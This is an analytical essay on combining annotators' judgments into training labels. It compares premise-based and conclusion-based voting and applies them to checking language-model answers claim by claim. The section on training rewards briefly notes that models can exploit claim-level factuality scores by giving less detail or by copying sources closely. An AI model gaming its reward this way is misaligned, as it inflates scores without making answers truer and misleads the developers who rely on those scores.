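When R means "P and Q", people who accept R also accept P and Q, so if a majority accepts R, a majority accepts each premise. As *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out, any conclusion that wins under the conclusion-based procedure therefore also wins under the premise-based one. The reverse fails when P and Q each have a majority but no majority accepts both. When R means "P or Q", the conclusion-based procedure is the more lenient one.

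### What each procedure gives up

The premise-based procedure violates independence. Suppose Annotator 3 changes their mind about Q and now rejects both premises. The votes on R stay the same, because Annotator 3 already rejected R. But Q now has only one supporter, so the label on R changes from "true" to "false". With an odd number of annotators, the procedure satisfies universal domain, anonymity, completeness and consistency. With an even number, the vote on a premise can tie. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that the procedure does not always return a single result, so the developer also needs a rule for breaking ties.

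The conclusion-based procedure is incomplete because it leaves P and Q unlabelled. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* considers this unacceptable for judgment aggregation in general, though perhaps sufficient in law. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, describes it more favourably, as reducing the agenda to the one claim that needs a decision. The impossibility theorem does not apply to an agenda that small.

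The missing labels don't matter if the developer only wants to train a model on R. Without them, the developer has no record of why R was rejected, but in the tap-water case the annotators' views could not settle this anyway, because once R is false, "P true, Q false" matches the same number of their premise judgments as "P false, Q true".

### How often each label is right

If R has a correct answer, a developer can ask which procedure finds it more often. Most work on this question starts from the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, more than one, vote on a claim. Each has the same competence p, which is above one half, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The majority is then right with a probability greater than p, and this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For three people, it is

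p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. With a competence of 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, use the theorem to compare the two procedures. They add several assumptions:

- Every annotator has the same competence on P as on Q, whether the premise is true or false.
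- An annotator who is right about P is no more or less likely to be right about Q.
- P and Q are equally likely to be true, and the truth of one gives no information about the other.

The last assumption matters only when averaging over true and false premises. The results below are for three annotators, each with a competence of 0.7.

| Premises that are true | One annotator is right about R | Premise-based label is right | Conclusion-based label is right |
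|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| One | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 91% | 95% | 98% |

If both premises are true, the premise-based label is right when the majority is right about each premise, which happens with probability 0.784², or 61%. Under the conclusion-based procedure, an annotator accepts R only if they judge both premises correctly, which happens with probability 0.7², or 49%. At least two of the three annotators therefore accept R 48.5% of the time.

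Now suppose that P is true and Q is false. The premise-based label is wrong only if the majority is right about P and wrong about Q, which happens 17% of the time (0.784 × 0.216). A single annotator wrongly accepts R 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), but the conclusion-based label is wrong only if at least two of the three annotators do so, which happens 11% of the time. If both premises are false, the premise-based label is wrong 4.7% of the time and the conclusion-based label is wrong 2.3% of the time.

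The pattern arises because an annotator must judge both premises true to accept R but need only judge one false to reject it. Mistakes about the premises therefore tend to produce votes against R, which makes the conclusion-based label less reliable when R is true and more reliable when R is false. Under the premise-based procedure, annotators who wrongly reject Q can be outvoted on Q before the label for R is derived. But the procedure can also combine a correct majority on one premise with a mistaken majority on the other, and so accept a conclusion that few annotators believe.

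When both premises are true, each person accepts R only 49% of the time, so by the jury theorem the conclusion-based label becomes less accurate as annotators are added. The decline is slow because 49% is close to one half. The label is right 47% of the time with 11 annotators, about 42% with 101 and about 2% with 10,001. The premise-based label becomes more accurate, and is right 85% of the time with 11 annotators and almost always with 101.

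An annotator with a competence of 0.6 accepts a true R only 36% of the time. With 11 such annotators and a true R, the conclusion-based label is right 17% of the time and the premise-based label 57%. If R is false, both labels become reliable as the group grows, provided competence exceeds one half.

Annotation projects rarely have 11 people per claim, and with three the two procedures are much closer in accuracy. If each premise is true half the time, so that R is true a quarter of the time, the premise-based procedure is right 80.7% of the time and the conclusion-based one 80.9%. If each premise is true 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure is more accurate, at 74% compared with 70%. If each is true 30% of the time, it is less accurate, at 87% compared with 89%. Bovens and Rabinowicz also find, more generally, that the premise-based procedure is more accurate in most conditions,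 but that the conclusion-based one can do better when annotators are few, their competence is low and the premises are usually false.

### Being right for the right reasons

An annotator can reach the correct answer on R through mistakes. Suppose the level was above the limit but the limit didn't apply. An annotator who believes the opposite on both points still correctly rejects R. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish between reaching the truth and reaching it for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure reaches the truth for the right reasons when the majority is right on each premise, and the conclusion-based procedure does so when a majority of annotators are each right about both premises.

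With three annotators of competence 0.7, majority votes on the premises get both right 61% of the time, and at least two annotators judge both premises correctly 49% of the time, whichever premises are true. When both premises are false, the conclusion-based label is right 98% of the time, but in about half of those cases fewer than two annotators have judged both premises correctly.

By this standard, the premise-based procedure is never worse than the conclusion-based one. If a majority of annotators are each right about both premises, then a majority is right about each premise, so the premise-based procedure succeeds whenever the conclusion-based one does. It also succeeds in some cases where different people form the two correct majorities. This advantage disappears if everyone who is right about P is also right about Q, because the majority that is right about P is then right about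 both premises.

Bovens and Rabinowicz connect this standard with the view that a group has knowledge only if good reasons support its true belief. They mention a rival view, reliabilism, which defines knowledge as true belief produced by a reliable method. A reliabilist would prefer the conclusion-based procedure in the cases where it is more accurate.

How much the reasons matter for training depends on how the developer uses them. If the training set contains only R, a label that is right by luck has the same effect as one that is right for good reasons. If it also contains the labels on P and Q, mistakes about the premises become false training targets. In the example with three annotators, at least one premise label is wrong 39% of the time, even though the label on R is often correct.

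### Rules between the two procedures

A developer could also count the votes on the premises and the votes on the conclusion together. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, study a family of rules that do this. Each rule picks the consistent set of labels closest to the annotators' average answers, and a number t sets how heavily the answers on R count. Their rule gives R the label "true" when, for each premise,

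(yes votes minus no votes on the premise) + t × (yes votes minus no votes on R)

is greater than zero. With t = 0, the votes on R have no influence and the rule is the premise-based procedure. As t grows without limit, the rule becomes the conclusion-based procedure. In the tap-water case, the margins are +1 for P, +1 for Q and −1 for R, so R gets the label "true" if t is below 1 and "false" otherwise.

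In a large group, the share of annotators who accept a true premise settles near p, and the share who accept a true R settles near p². The rule then labels a true R correctly if

(2p − 1) + t(2p² − 1) > 0.

This gives a minimum competence of 0.5 for the premise-based procedure, about 0.618 for t = 1 and about 0.707 for the conclusion-based procedure. At a competence of 0.7, a large group gets the right answer with any weight below 20, but the conclusion-based procedure fails because it ignores the votes on the premises.

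Hartmann and colleagues recommend a low weight on the conclusion unless the group is small and its members are barely competent. In such groups, a majority for a premise can easily arise by chance, and the premise-based procedure then accepts too many false conclusions.

They also compare these rules with an ideal decision-maker who knows how competent the annotators are and how often the premises are true, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of R. With 11 annotators and premises that are true 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure came very close to this ideal. When the decision-maker had to guess the annotators' competence, overestimating it did little harm, but underestimating it made the conclusions very unreliable.

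### When one kind of error is worse

A useless procedure can have high overall accuracy. List gives the example of a medical test that always comes back negative. If the disease is rare, the test is right almost every time, but it never detects a case. He therefore recommends looking separately at how often a procedure accepts true conclusions and how often it rejects false ones. A conclusion-based vote in a large group can resemble this test, since at a competence of 0.7 it ends up rejecting R whether R is true or false.

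*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares the procedures by their true-positive rate, which is the share of true conclusions accepted, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of false conclusions accepted. It calculates the false-positive rate for the hardest case, in which one premise is true and the other false. The approach comes from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis. With 11 annotators and a competence of 0.7, the premise-based procedure has a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 7%, while the conclusion-based procedure has rates of 47% and 1%.

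Alabert and Farré score a rule by the difference between the two rates, which is zero for random guessing. They prove that the premise-based procedure scores higher for any odd number of annotators, three or more, and any competence above one half. The result also holds if false negatives count for more than false positives.

The conclusion-based procedure can do better than the premise-based one if false positives count for more than false negatives. The table gives the weight ratio above which this happens, derived from Alabert and Farré's results. A value of 3 means that the false-positive rate must carry more than three times the weight of the false-negative rate.

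| Competence | 3 annotators | 11 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 0.90 | 9 | about 64 |

A developer who considers teaching a model a falsehood slightly worse than omitting a truth should therefore still prefer the premise-based label in most cases. But with three annotators of modest competence, a developer who considers it moderately worse should prefer the conclusion-based label.

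These weights apply to rates, so they also have to reflect how many claims are true. In the example where each premise is true half the time, three quarters of the conclusions are false, so the false-positive rate affects three times as many claims as the false-negative rate. This explains why Bovens and Rabinowicz sometimes favour the conclusion-based procedure, although it is never better under the equal weights in Alabert and Farré's theorem.

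Alabert and Farré also propose an intermediate rule, which accepts R when the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. With 11 annotators and a competence of 0.7, the rule has a true-positive rate of 61% and a false-positive rate of 2%. With three or five annotators, it always gives the same label as the conclusion-based procedure, so most annotation projects would gain nothing by using it.

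### Unequal competence and shared mistakes

Real annotators differ in competence. According to Bovens and Rabinowicz, the jury theorem still holds if the average competence is above one half. Alabert and Farré explain how to calculate the error rates when each annotator has a different competence, but consider general theorems hard to obtain.

Suppose one annotator has a competence of 0.9 and the other two have 0.6, so the average is still 0.7. If both premises are true, the premise-based label is right 63% of the time and the conclusion-based label 50%, almost the same as before. But the best annotator alone would be right 81% of the time. In this case, identifying the expert would help more than choosing between the two procedures.

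Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting under either procedure. If all three annotators copy their answers from the same page, the group is no better than one person. With a competence of 0.7 and two true premises, both procedures are then right 49% of the time. But Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can still be more trustworthy than a single voter when common opinion leaders influence the votes only to some extent.

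The premises may also be related, as when a city with high lead levels is more likely to fall under strict rules. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with seven annotators and found only modest effects. At a competence of two thirds, voting rules that put little weight on the conclusion still did best, while at three fifths a weight near 1 on the conclusion was preferable. Their model for this test generally allows the conclusion to be true while a premise is false. The definition of R excludes that case, so the finding is only a rough guide to claims like R.

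### When the conclusion is easier to judge

The calculations so far assume that annotators judge the premises directly and then derive the conclusion. List points out that people sometimes know more about the conclusion than about the premises. In one of his examples, the board of a space agency must decide whether a shuttle is safe, and it is safe only if every component works. The members may be able to tell that something is wrong without knowing which part is faulty.

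A fact-checker may face the same difficulty with a financial report. Say the conclusion is "all three figures are correct", but one of them is wrong. Each annotator has a 60% chance of noticing that the figures don't add up, and those who notice blame one figure. Overall, an annotator has a 30% chance of blaming the first figure, 20% the second and 10% the third. If three annotators vote on the conclusion, they correctly reject it 65% of the time. If they vote on each figure, they reject the conclusion only when at least two of them blame the same figure, which happens 35% of the time. As more annotators are added, the conclusion-based label becomes almost certain to be right. The premise-based label becomes almost certain to be wrong, because most annotators don't blame any given figure.

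List concludes that annotators should vote on the claims where their competence is above one half. The premise-based procedure is therefore better when this holds only for the premises, and the conclusion-based procedure is better when it holds only for the conclusion. A developer can find out which case applies by testing annotators on premises and conclusions whose correct answers are known.

### The label depends on the choice of premises

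One objection to the premise-based procedure is that the same conclusion can have more than one set of premises. Suppose P is true if the January sample was above the limit (A) or the July sample was above it (B). Q is true if a federal rule applied the limit to the samples (C) or a state rule applied it (D). The three annotators hold the same views on P, Q and R as before, but now give their reasons.

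| | A: January | B: July | C: federal | D: state | P: A or B | Q: C or D | R: P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Annotator 2 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Annotator 3 | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

If the developer treats P and Q as the premises, R gets the label "true". If the developer treats A, B, C and D as the premises, a majority rejects each of them, so P and Q are false by deduction, and so is R, even though nobody's judgments have changed. Bovens and Rabinowicz, who give an abstract example with this structure, call the premise-based procedure unstable for this reason. The conclusion-based procedure rejects R in either case because it doesn't use the premises.

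The order of voting can matter even without new premises. List describes a general method in which a group considers claims in a fixed order, votes on each one that its earlier decisions leave open, and deduces the rest. If the group votes on P and Q first, it accepts all three tap-water claims. If it votes on R first and then on P, it rejects R and accepts P, so it must reject Q, although two of the three annotators accept Q. If it votes on Q second instead, it must reject P.

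List's reply is that the order should depend on what the annotators can judge well. Suppose each annotator has a 70% chance of being right about A and the same chance for B, and judges them independently. If both samples were below the limit, each annotator correctly rejects P only 49% of the time, because one mistaken "yes" is enough to make them accept it. Three annotators then have a 61% chance of reaching the right answer on P if they vote on each sample separately, compared with 49% if they vote on P directly. But annotators who have seen only a summary of the year's results may be able to judge P without being able to judge the January or July sample reliably.

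This reply gives the developer a reason to prefer one set of premises, but it requires evidence about competence at each level. Without such evidence, the choice remains partly arbitrary. The developer should at least choose the premises before seeing the votes, since choosing them afterwards could amount to choosing the label.

### Annotators can misreport a premise

Another objection to the premise-based procedure is that it can reward dishonest votes. Annotator 3 rejects P, accepts Q and therefore rejects R. If Annotator 3 votes honestly, Q gets a majority and R is labeled "true", which Annotator 3 thinks is wrong. Voting against Q as well would change the label to "false". Annotator 2 can do the same by voting against P. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither can do better than vote honestly.

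Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, show that a rule with universal domain can't be manipulated exactly when it is independent and monotone. The premise-based procedure isn't independent, so it is open to manipulation. They also prove that if the agenda includes the rule linking the premises to the conclusion, only dictatorships both prevent manipulation and always give complete and consistent results. This result assumes that the group can accept or reject any claim that logic alone doesn't settle.

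People who have an opportunity to misreport won't necessarily use it. Dietrich and List distinguish people who care about the group's verdicts on the premises from people who care only about the conclusion. Those who care about the premises have no incentive to misreport, because a false vote on Q can only make the verdict on Q worse from their point of view. Those who care only about the conclusion do best by voting to accept both premises if they accept R and to reject both if they don't.

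If everyone follows that strategy, the premise-based procedure gives R the same label as an honest conclusion-based vote. That limits the damage to R, but the strategy also changes the labels on the premises. In the tap-water case, P and Q would each lose by two votes to one, although a majority believes each of them. A developer who trains on the premise labels would teach the model two answers that most annotators privately reject.

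Strategic voting may also be benign. De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, study people who all want the group to reach the right decision and who take one another's voting into account. They prove that voting on the premises uses information more efficiently in any finite group. In large groups, however, the advantage is generally marginal, because voters can adjust for the bias of a vote on the conclusion. Annotators who work separately and know little about one another's competence are unlikely to adjust for it accurately.

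Paid annotators usually gain nothing from a particular label on R, so deliberate misreporting may be rare on routine claims, but it is a greater risk on political ones. An annotator who is sure that the city is innocent may also reason backwards from that conclusion and judge the premises less carefully, which has the same effect as misreporting but involves no intent to deceive. List suggests that public discussion can discourage strategic voting, because people risk exposure and tend to become more cooperative, but neither effect applies to annotators who work alone.

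A developer can instead give P and Q to different annotators without showing them R. Annotators who don't know which conclusion depends on their answer have less opportunity to steer it. The labels on P, Q and R remain consistent because the developer deduces R rather than asking anyone to judge it.

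## Splitting answers into small claims for checking

Developers already use something like the premise-based procedure to check long answers from language models. A model first splits the answer into atomic claims. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt and Dennig, 2025) defines these as indivisible statements that stand on their own and express one relation or attribute. A search program then finds evidence about each claim, and a person or another model judges the claim against that evidence. A formula combines the verdicts into a score or label for the whole answer.

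VERISCORE, the tool by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, so it ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It uses each claim as a search query and judges it against up to ten results. If the answer contains C claims and the results support S of them, the answer's precision is S/C. A model could reach perfect precision with one safe sentence, so the score also includes recall, which is S/K with a maximum of 1. K is the median number of claims across all the models' answers to that type of question. The score for the answer is

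2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With K = 16, an answer with eight supported claims out of ten has a precision of 80%, a recall of 50% and a score of 62%.

### An average is not a deduction

VERISCORE's standard for a single claim resembles the link between P, Q and R, because a claim counts as supported only if the evidence supports every part of it. But the checker judges the whole claim at once, so the parts get no separate verdicts. Metropolitansky and Larson split claims further into sub-claims, but only to help find evidence, and their system still judges the full claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested a version closer to the premise-based procedure, judging each atomic fact separately and counting a claim as supported only if all its facts were.

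The usual score for a whole answer is its precision, the share of its claims that are true. Suppose a city's tap water stayed within the lead limit in 2024, and a user asks whether it broke the limit. A model wrongly answers that it did, and correctly adds that the city has 40,000 households, tests its water every month and publishes the results each spring. The answer has a precision of 75%, although it is wrong about the only thing the user asked. A developer could instead label an answer true only if all its claims are true. This answer would then fail, but so would one that was right about the limit and wrong about the number of households.

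Neither formula treats the claims as premises of the main point. P and Q together determine R, but the number of households is irrelevant to R. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tests scores on answers in which a language model has changed the most important piece of information. For questions with one correct answer, the altered answers contained about 22 claims on average, of which four or five were vital. An unweighted score falls by less than five percentage points if the change makes one claim false, and by only about 20 percentage points if it makes all the vital claims false. The paper proposes weighting claims by importance.

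An average also depends on how finely the model splits the text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE, an earlier tool, produced four overlapping claims about one museum: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If an answer makes one true statement and one false one, its precision is 50%. Splitting the true statement into four overlapping claims raises this to 80%. Requiring every claim to be true gives the same label either way, as long as the checker makes no mistakes.

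### How JSFactCheckBench combines three verdicts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset of 1,913 claims from language models' answers. The researchers used a pool of eleven models to collect two answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. A language model split the 170 answers into claims, filling in missing names and context. For each claim, a search returned up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved web domains, such as those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. The list left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have given away the verdict.

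Three professional annotators judged every claim independently, using the same pages. They could read the question and the full answer. They chose "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information" as of a stated date, or marked the claim as impossible to evaluate, for example because it was an opinion. For a "supported" or "refuted" verdict, they normally recorded the passage that had decided it. The researchers then combined the three verdicts as follows:

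- "Supported" or "refuted" overrides "not enough information", even if only one annotator chose it.
- If some annotators chose "supported" and others "refuted", the majority decides.
- "Unevaluable" and "unclear" count only if all three annotators agree on them.
- If these rules give no answer, two further annotators discuss the claim and decide.

Suppose the claim is "the measured lead level was above the limit". Annotator 1 finds the figure in a table on the sixth page and answers "supported". Annotators 2 and 3 miss it and answer "not enough information". Plain majority voting labels the claim "not enough information", two to one, while JSFactCheckBench's rule labels it "supported". The accompanying table compares the two methods on this and other splits.

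| The three verdicts | Plain majority | JSFactCheckBench |
|---|---|---|
| supported, not enough information, not enough information | not enough information | supported |
| supported, unevaluable, unevaluable | unevaluable | supported |
| supported, refuted, refuted | refuted | refuted |
| supported, refuted, not enough information | no majority | further annotators decide |

Niwa and colleagues justify the override by pointing out that a "supported" or "refuted" verdict comes with evidence. This makes sense if annotators often overlook evidence. Suppose the pages settle a claim and each of three annotators independently has a 60% chance of noticing the decisive passage. At least one notices it 94% of the time, but a majority does so only 65% of the time. The override does harm when annotators read too much into a passage. If the pages don't settle the claim and each annotator independently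 has a 10% chance of wrongly seeing support, the override produces a false "supported" 27% of the time, compared with 3% for majority voting.

The justification also has an exception. If a claim says something has not happened, and no page mentions it happening, the guidelines tell annotators to answer "supported" without citing a passage. One annotator who finds nothing can then override two who consider that inconclusive.

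The rules settled 98% of the factuality labels, which left about 40 claims for discussion. To check the results, two additional annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both agreed with the dataset's label on 94% of them. They received the passage behind the original judgment, so the check shows that people read the chosen passages in the same way, but not whether the first three annotators had missed better evidence elsewhere. Niwa and colleagues do not report how often one annotator overrode two, so the rule's effect on the dataset is unknown.

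In the theorists' terms, the rule is anonymous and independent, but it applies different standards to different labels. When every annotator answers "supported" or "refuted", the rule is ordinary majority voting, so it cannot guarantee consistent labels for linked claims.

JSFactCheckBench labels single claims but doesn't combine the labels into a verdict on the whole answer. It also records, by majority vote, how each claim relates to the question: 25% of the claims answer it directly, 65% give related information and 9% are irrelevant. All six language models that Niwa and colleagues tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the direct answers than on the related information, though the gap was statistically significant for only three. An average over all claims hides this weakness because most of the claims give related information.

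### Verdicts from questions and answers, and verdicts on the whole

AVERITEC, the dataset by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, splits the evidence into questions and answers, whereas JSFactCheckBench splits the text being checked. An annotator writes an average of 2.6 questions per claim and answers them from web pages. Later questions can build on earlier answers. Only 17% of the answers are a plain yes or no, so most could not serve as premises in the theorists' sense. The person who gives the second verdict reads all the answers together and writes a justification, which may rely on common sense. In one example from the paper, the claim is that half of a group had been vaccinated by 1 February. The evidence shows 33% on 31 January, and the annotator may reason that such a jump in one day is unlikely, which no fixed rule would deduce from separate labels.

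Other datasets record one verdict on the whole claim. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) presents 500 claims, each with a fact-checker's article. Annotators picked out the sentences that together determine the verdict and labelled the claim true, false or half-true. Krippendorff's α was 0.64 for the verdict but only 0.44 for the choice of sentences. The annotators had all read a journalist's discussion of whether the claim was true, which probably helped them agree on the verdict. The label "half-true" can record a mixed result, but it doesn't identify which part of the claim is false.

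Datasets of summaries often have a single verdict too. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. An annotator who follows this definition is using the conclusion-based procedure, with the sentences as premises. Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested whether annotators do this in *Averaging Bias* (2026). They had five language models judge every sentence in four datasets, then compared the human verdict on each summary with each model's lowest and average judgments. If annotators followed the definition, their verdicts should match the lowest judgment better. The average matched better for all five models in two datasets, and for three of the five in the other two. In the largest dataset, of 20,000 summaries, the human verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the most accurate model's average judgment and 0.39 with its lowest.

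Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest judgment completely and the average only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found that all five models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to hold. They also reviewed a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. The source did not support 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. Summaries with this disagreement made up 40% of those that people had called faithful in one dataset, but only 2% in another.

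This finding complicates the comparison of premise-based and conclusion-based voting, which assumes that an annotator who rejects a premise also rejects the conclusion. Under that assumption, votes on a conclusion with many parts are too strict. Annotators who instead average across the parts are too lenient, and a model trained on their labels may learn that a long answer with one error is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues raise this risk but did not train a model to test it.

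### What splitting does to agreement

Splitting can help annotators agree. In *FECT*, Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025) studied claims that a company's software had generated about customer calls, such as why a customer had chosen a plan. Without guidance, two annotators had a κ of 0.28. The researchers then told them to divide each claim into small units, check the concrete words separately from the interpretive ones, and accept the claim only if every unit passed. κ rose to 0.58, but splitting may not account for the whole increase, because the new guidelines also explained what kind of evidence each unit needed. The researchers later reported a κ of 0.82, but they had by then removed the claims that people could reasonably judge either way, so that figure is little evidence about splitting.

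Annotators must also agree on what the claims are. In *VISTA* (2025), which covers dialogues, annotators' lists of claims overlapped well, with an average F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means identical lists. The annotators all started from the same automatically generated list, which they could edit, so people who split the text from scratch would probably agree less. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that existing splitting methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that context can always resolve it. If the model uses one reading of an ambiguous phrase such as "broke the limit" without flagging the ambiguity, annotators may agree perfectly about a claim that the original answer never made.

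### What splitting does to accuracy and cost

Studies disagree on whether splitting answers improves accuracy, as Hu, Long and Wang (2024) noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas*. *MiniCheck* found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, while time and cost rose two to four times. *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight loss in accuracy, which it attributes to requiring support for every atomic fact, including minor ones that are hard to verify. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions led the model to side issues.

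*CREDENCE* (2026) reports gains on all five datasets it tested, from 0.2 percentage points on simple claims to 25.8 on scientific ones. However, it describes two incompatible rules for combining the labels of a claim's parts. In one passage, the claim gets the majority label, while in another it is refuted if any part is refuted. A claim with two supported parts and one refuted part would be "supported" under the first rule and "refuted" under the second. The gains are therefore hard to attribute to a particular procedure.

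Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, and annotators marked the evidence for each one. A language model then judged the original rumours with different kinds of help. The table gives its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights true and false claims equally.

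| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and its evidence | 0.56 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, and the evidence for the whole claim | 0.59 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Sub-claims with a model's labels, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Sub-claims with a model's labels, and the evidence for the whole claim | 0.43 |

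The best result required people to supply both the evidence and the correct labels, which amounts to giving the model most of the answer. Splitting made the results much worse when the model labeled the sub-claims itself and used evidence for the whole claim, the setup closest to an automatic pipeline. On two other datasets, the model received unlabeled sub-claims and the evidence for the whole claim. The score fell from 0.76 to 0.69 on one and changed little on the other. As List argued about human voters, deducing a conclusion from premises helps only if the checker can judge the premises well.

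Lost context is one reason checkers judge the parts badly. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) divided claims into who, what, when, where, why and how, and had models find evidence for each element separately. One model's accuracy on a set of Wikipedia claims fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Rechecking the evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. But splitting sometimes improved the reasons behind a verdict. With another model and dataset, accuracy fell from 67% to 51%, while the share of "supports" verdicts whose cited text supported the claim rose from 30% to 73%. A developer who wants verdicts to rest on sound evidence may accept some loss of accuracy.

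Restoring context can cause a different mistake. When Niwa and colleagues showed models the full answer around a claim, four smaller models became much worse at judging the claim. One called 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, even though its instructions said not to treat the answer as evidence.

Splits can also be wrong. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its model sometimes left a statement with several parts as one unit, and the checker then accepted the whole statement when the evidence supported only some of its parts.

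Human checking is expensive. In JSFactCheckBench, three verdicts on a claim took about nine minutes and cost $7.50, or about $86 per answer. *MUCH* (2025) had two language models label about 34,000 claims for roughly $50 in total. It allows only the labels "factual" and "non-factual", because most disagreements between annotators had arisen over a neutral label. Without that label, annotators cannot report that the evidence is insufficient.

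### When true claims add up to a misleading answer

Suppose lead levels in the city rose in March and the utility changed its water treatment in May. An answer that reads "The utility changed its treatment. Lead levels rose." contains two true claims but wrongly suggests that the change caused the rise. Annotators cannot catch this error by judging each claim separately, however many of them vote.

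Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built 1,303 test cases of this kind from summaries of books and television episodes. They had a language model list the events in each summary, shuffled them, and had the model write a smooth story in the new order. They then measured how often a checker rated an accurate summary above a misleading one. FActScore, a widely used tool that checks atomic facts, did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same language model did so 64% of the time when it judged the whole text at once, the best result of any existing checker. A new method that also checks the order of events beat the other claim-level tools by more than eight points.

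*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth. It adds that even a split that preserves truth could lose what a reader would infer from the original. AVERITEC partly addresses this with the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Only a person who looks at the whole claim can assign this label, which applies to about 6% to 8% of AVERITEC's claims.

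### Training rewards built from claim checks

Developers also use claim-level checks to train models directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that models can exploit claim-level scores by giving less detail, and that the usual claim-checking tools are too slow to score answers during training.

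*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes two such rewards. One is a continuous score derived from VERISCORE, with added terms for detail and relevance to discourage very short answers. The other is binary and depends on a check against retrieved documents. Both methods penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting version.

The choice of formula affects which claims are worth making. If a developer used Song and colleagues' score as the reward, it would equal 2S/(C + K) for any answer with no more than K supported claims. Adding one more claim then raises the expected score whenever its chance of passing the check exceeds half the current score. For example, if K = 10, an answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%, so the model gains by adding any claim with more than a 40% chance of passing, including some that will probably fail. A binary reward that required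 every claim to pass would instead discourage any doubtful addition, because it would lower the chance of a reward, and the safest answer would be very short.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage and truthfulness separately. It measures coverage against a checklist of facts prepared in advance and uses a second model to score the truthfulness of the claims, which avoids slow web searches during training. The checklist contains verified facts that the original model could already state, so the reward encourages the model to express what it knows.

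These methods combine several criteria but use a single automatic checker to judge each claim, with no vote among graders and no record of disagreement. People's disagreements matter only at an earlier stage, as when Song and colleagues used majority verdicts to choose the model whose labels trained their checker. The choice of checker is therefore important. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five leading automatic measures of factuality on 11 datasets and found them inconsistent with one another and biased against answers that paraphrased the source heavily or drew on distant parts of it. A model trained on one of these measures could learn to copy its sources closely, which would raise its score without making its claims any truer.

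## Weighting annotators and searching for a consistent set of labels

Unlike majority voting, latent-truth models give careful annotators more weight than careless ones. They assume that every claim has one correct label, which nobody observes directly, and treat the votes as noisy reports of it. A developer who knows how often each annotator is wrong can then calculate the probability that each label is correct.

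### Weighting votes by competence

Suppose that true and false claims are equally common, that annotators make their mistakes independently, and that each has the same competence p on true claims as on false ones. If a claim is true, everyone who accepted it was right and everyone who rejected it was wrong. The probability of that is p for each person who accepted, multiplied by 1 − p for each person who rejected. If the claim is false, p and 1 − p change places. Dividing the probability of the votes if the claim is true by their probability if it is false gives the odds that it is true. Each acceptance multiplies these odds by p/(1 − p), and each rejection divides them by the same amount. With logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, so each annotator has a weight of

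w = log(p/(1 − p)).

The developer adds the weight w of each annotator who accepts the claim, subtracts the weight of each who rejects it, and labels the claim "true" if the total is above zero. An annotator who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight. For any set of votes, this rule picks whichever is more probable, that the claim is true or that it is false, so no other rule can be wrong less often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the result to a 1982 article by Nitzan and Paroush.

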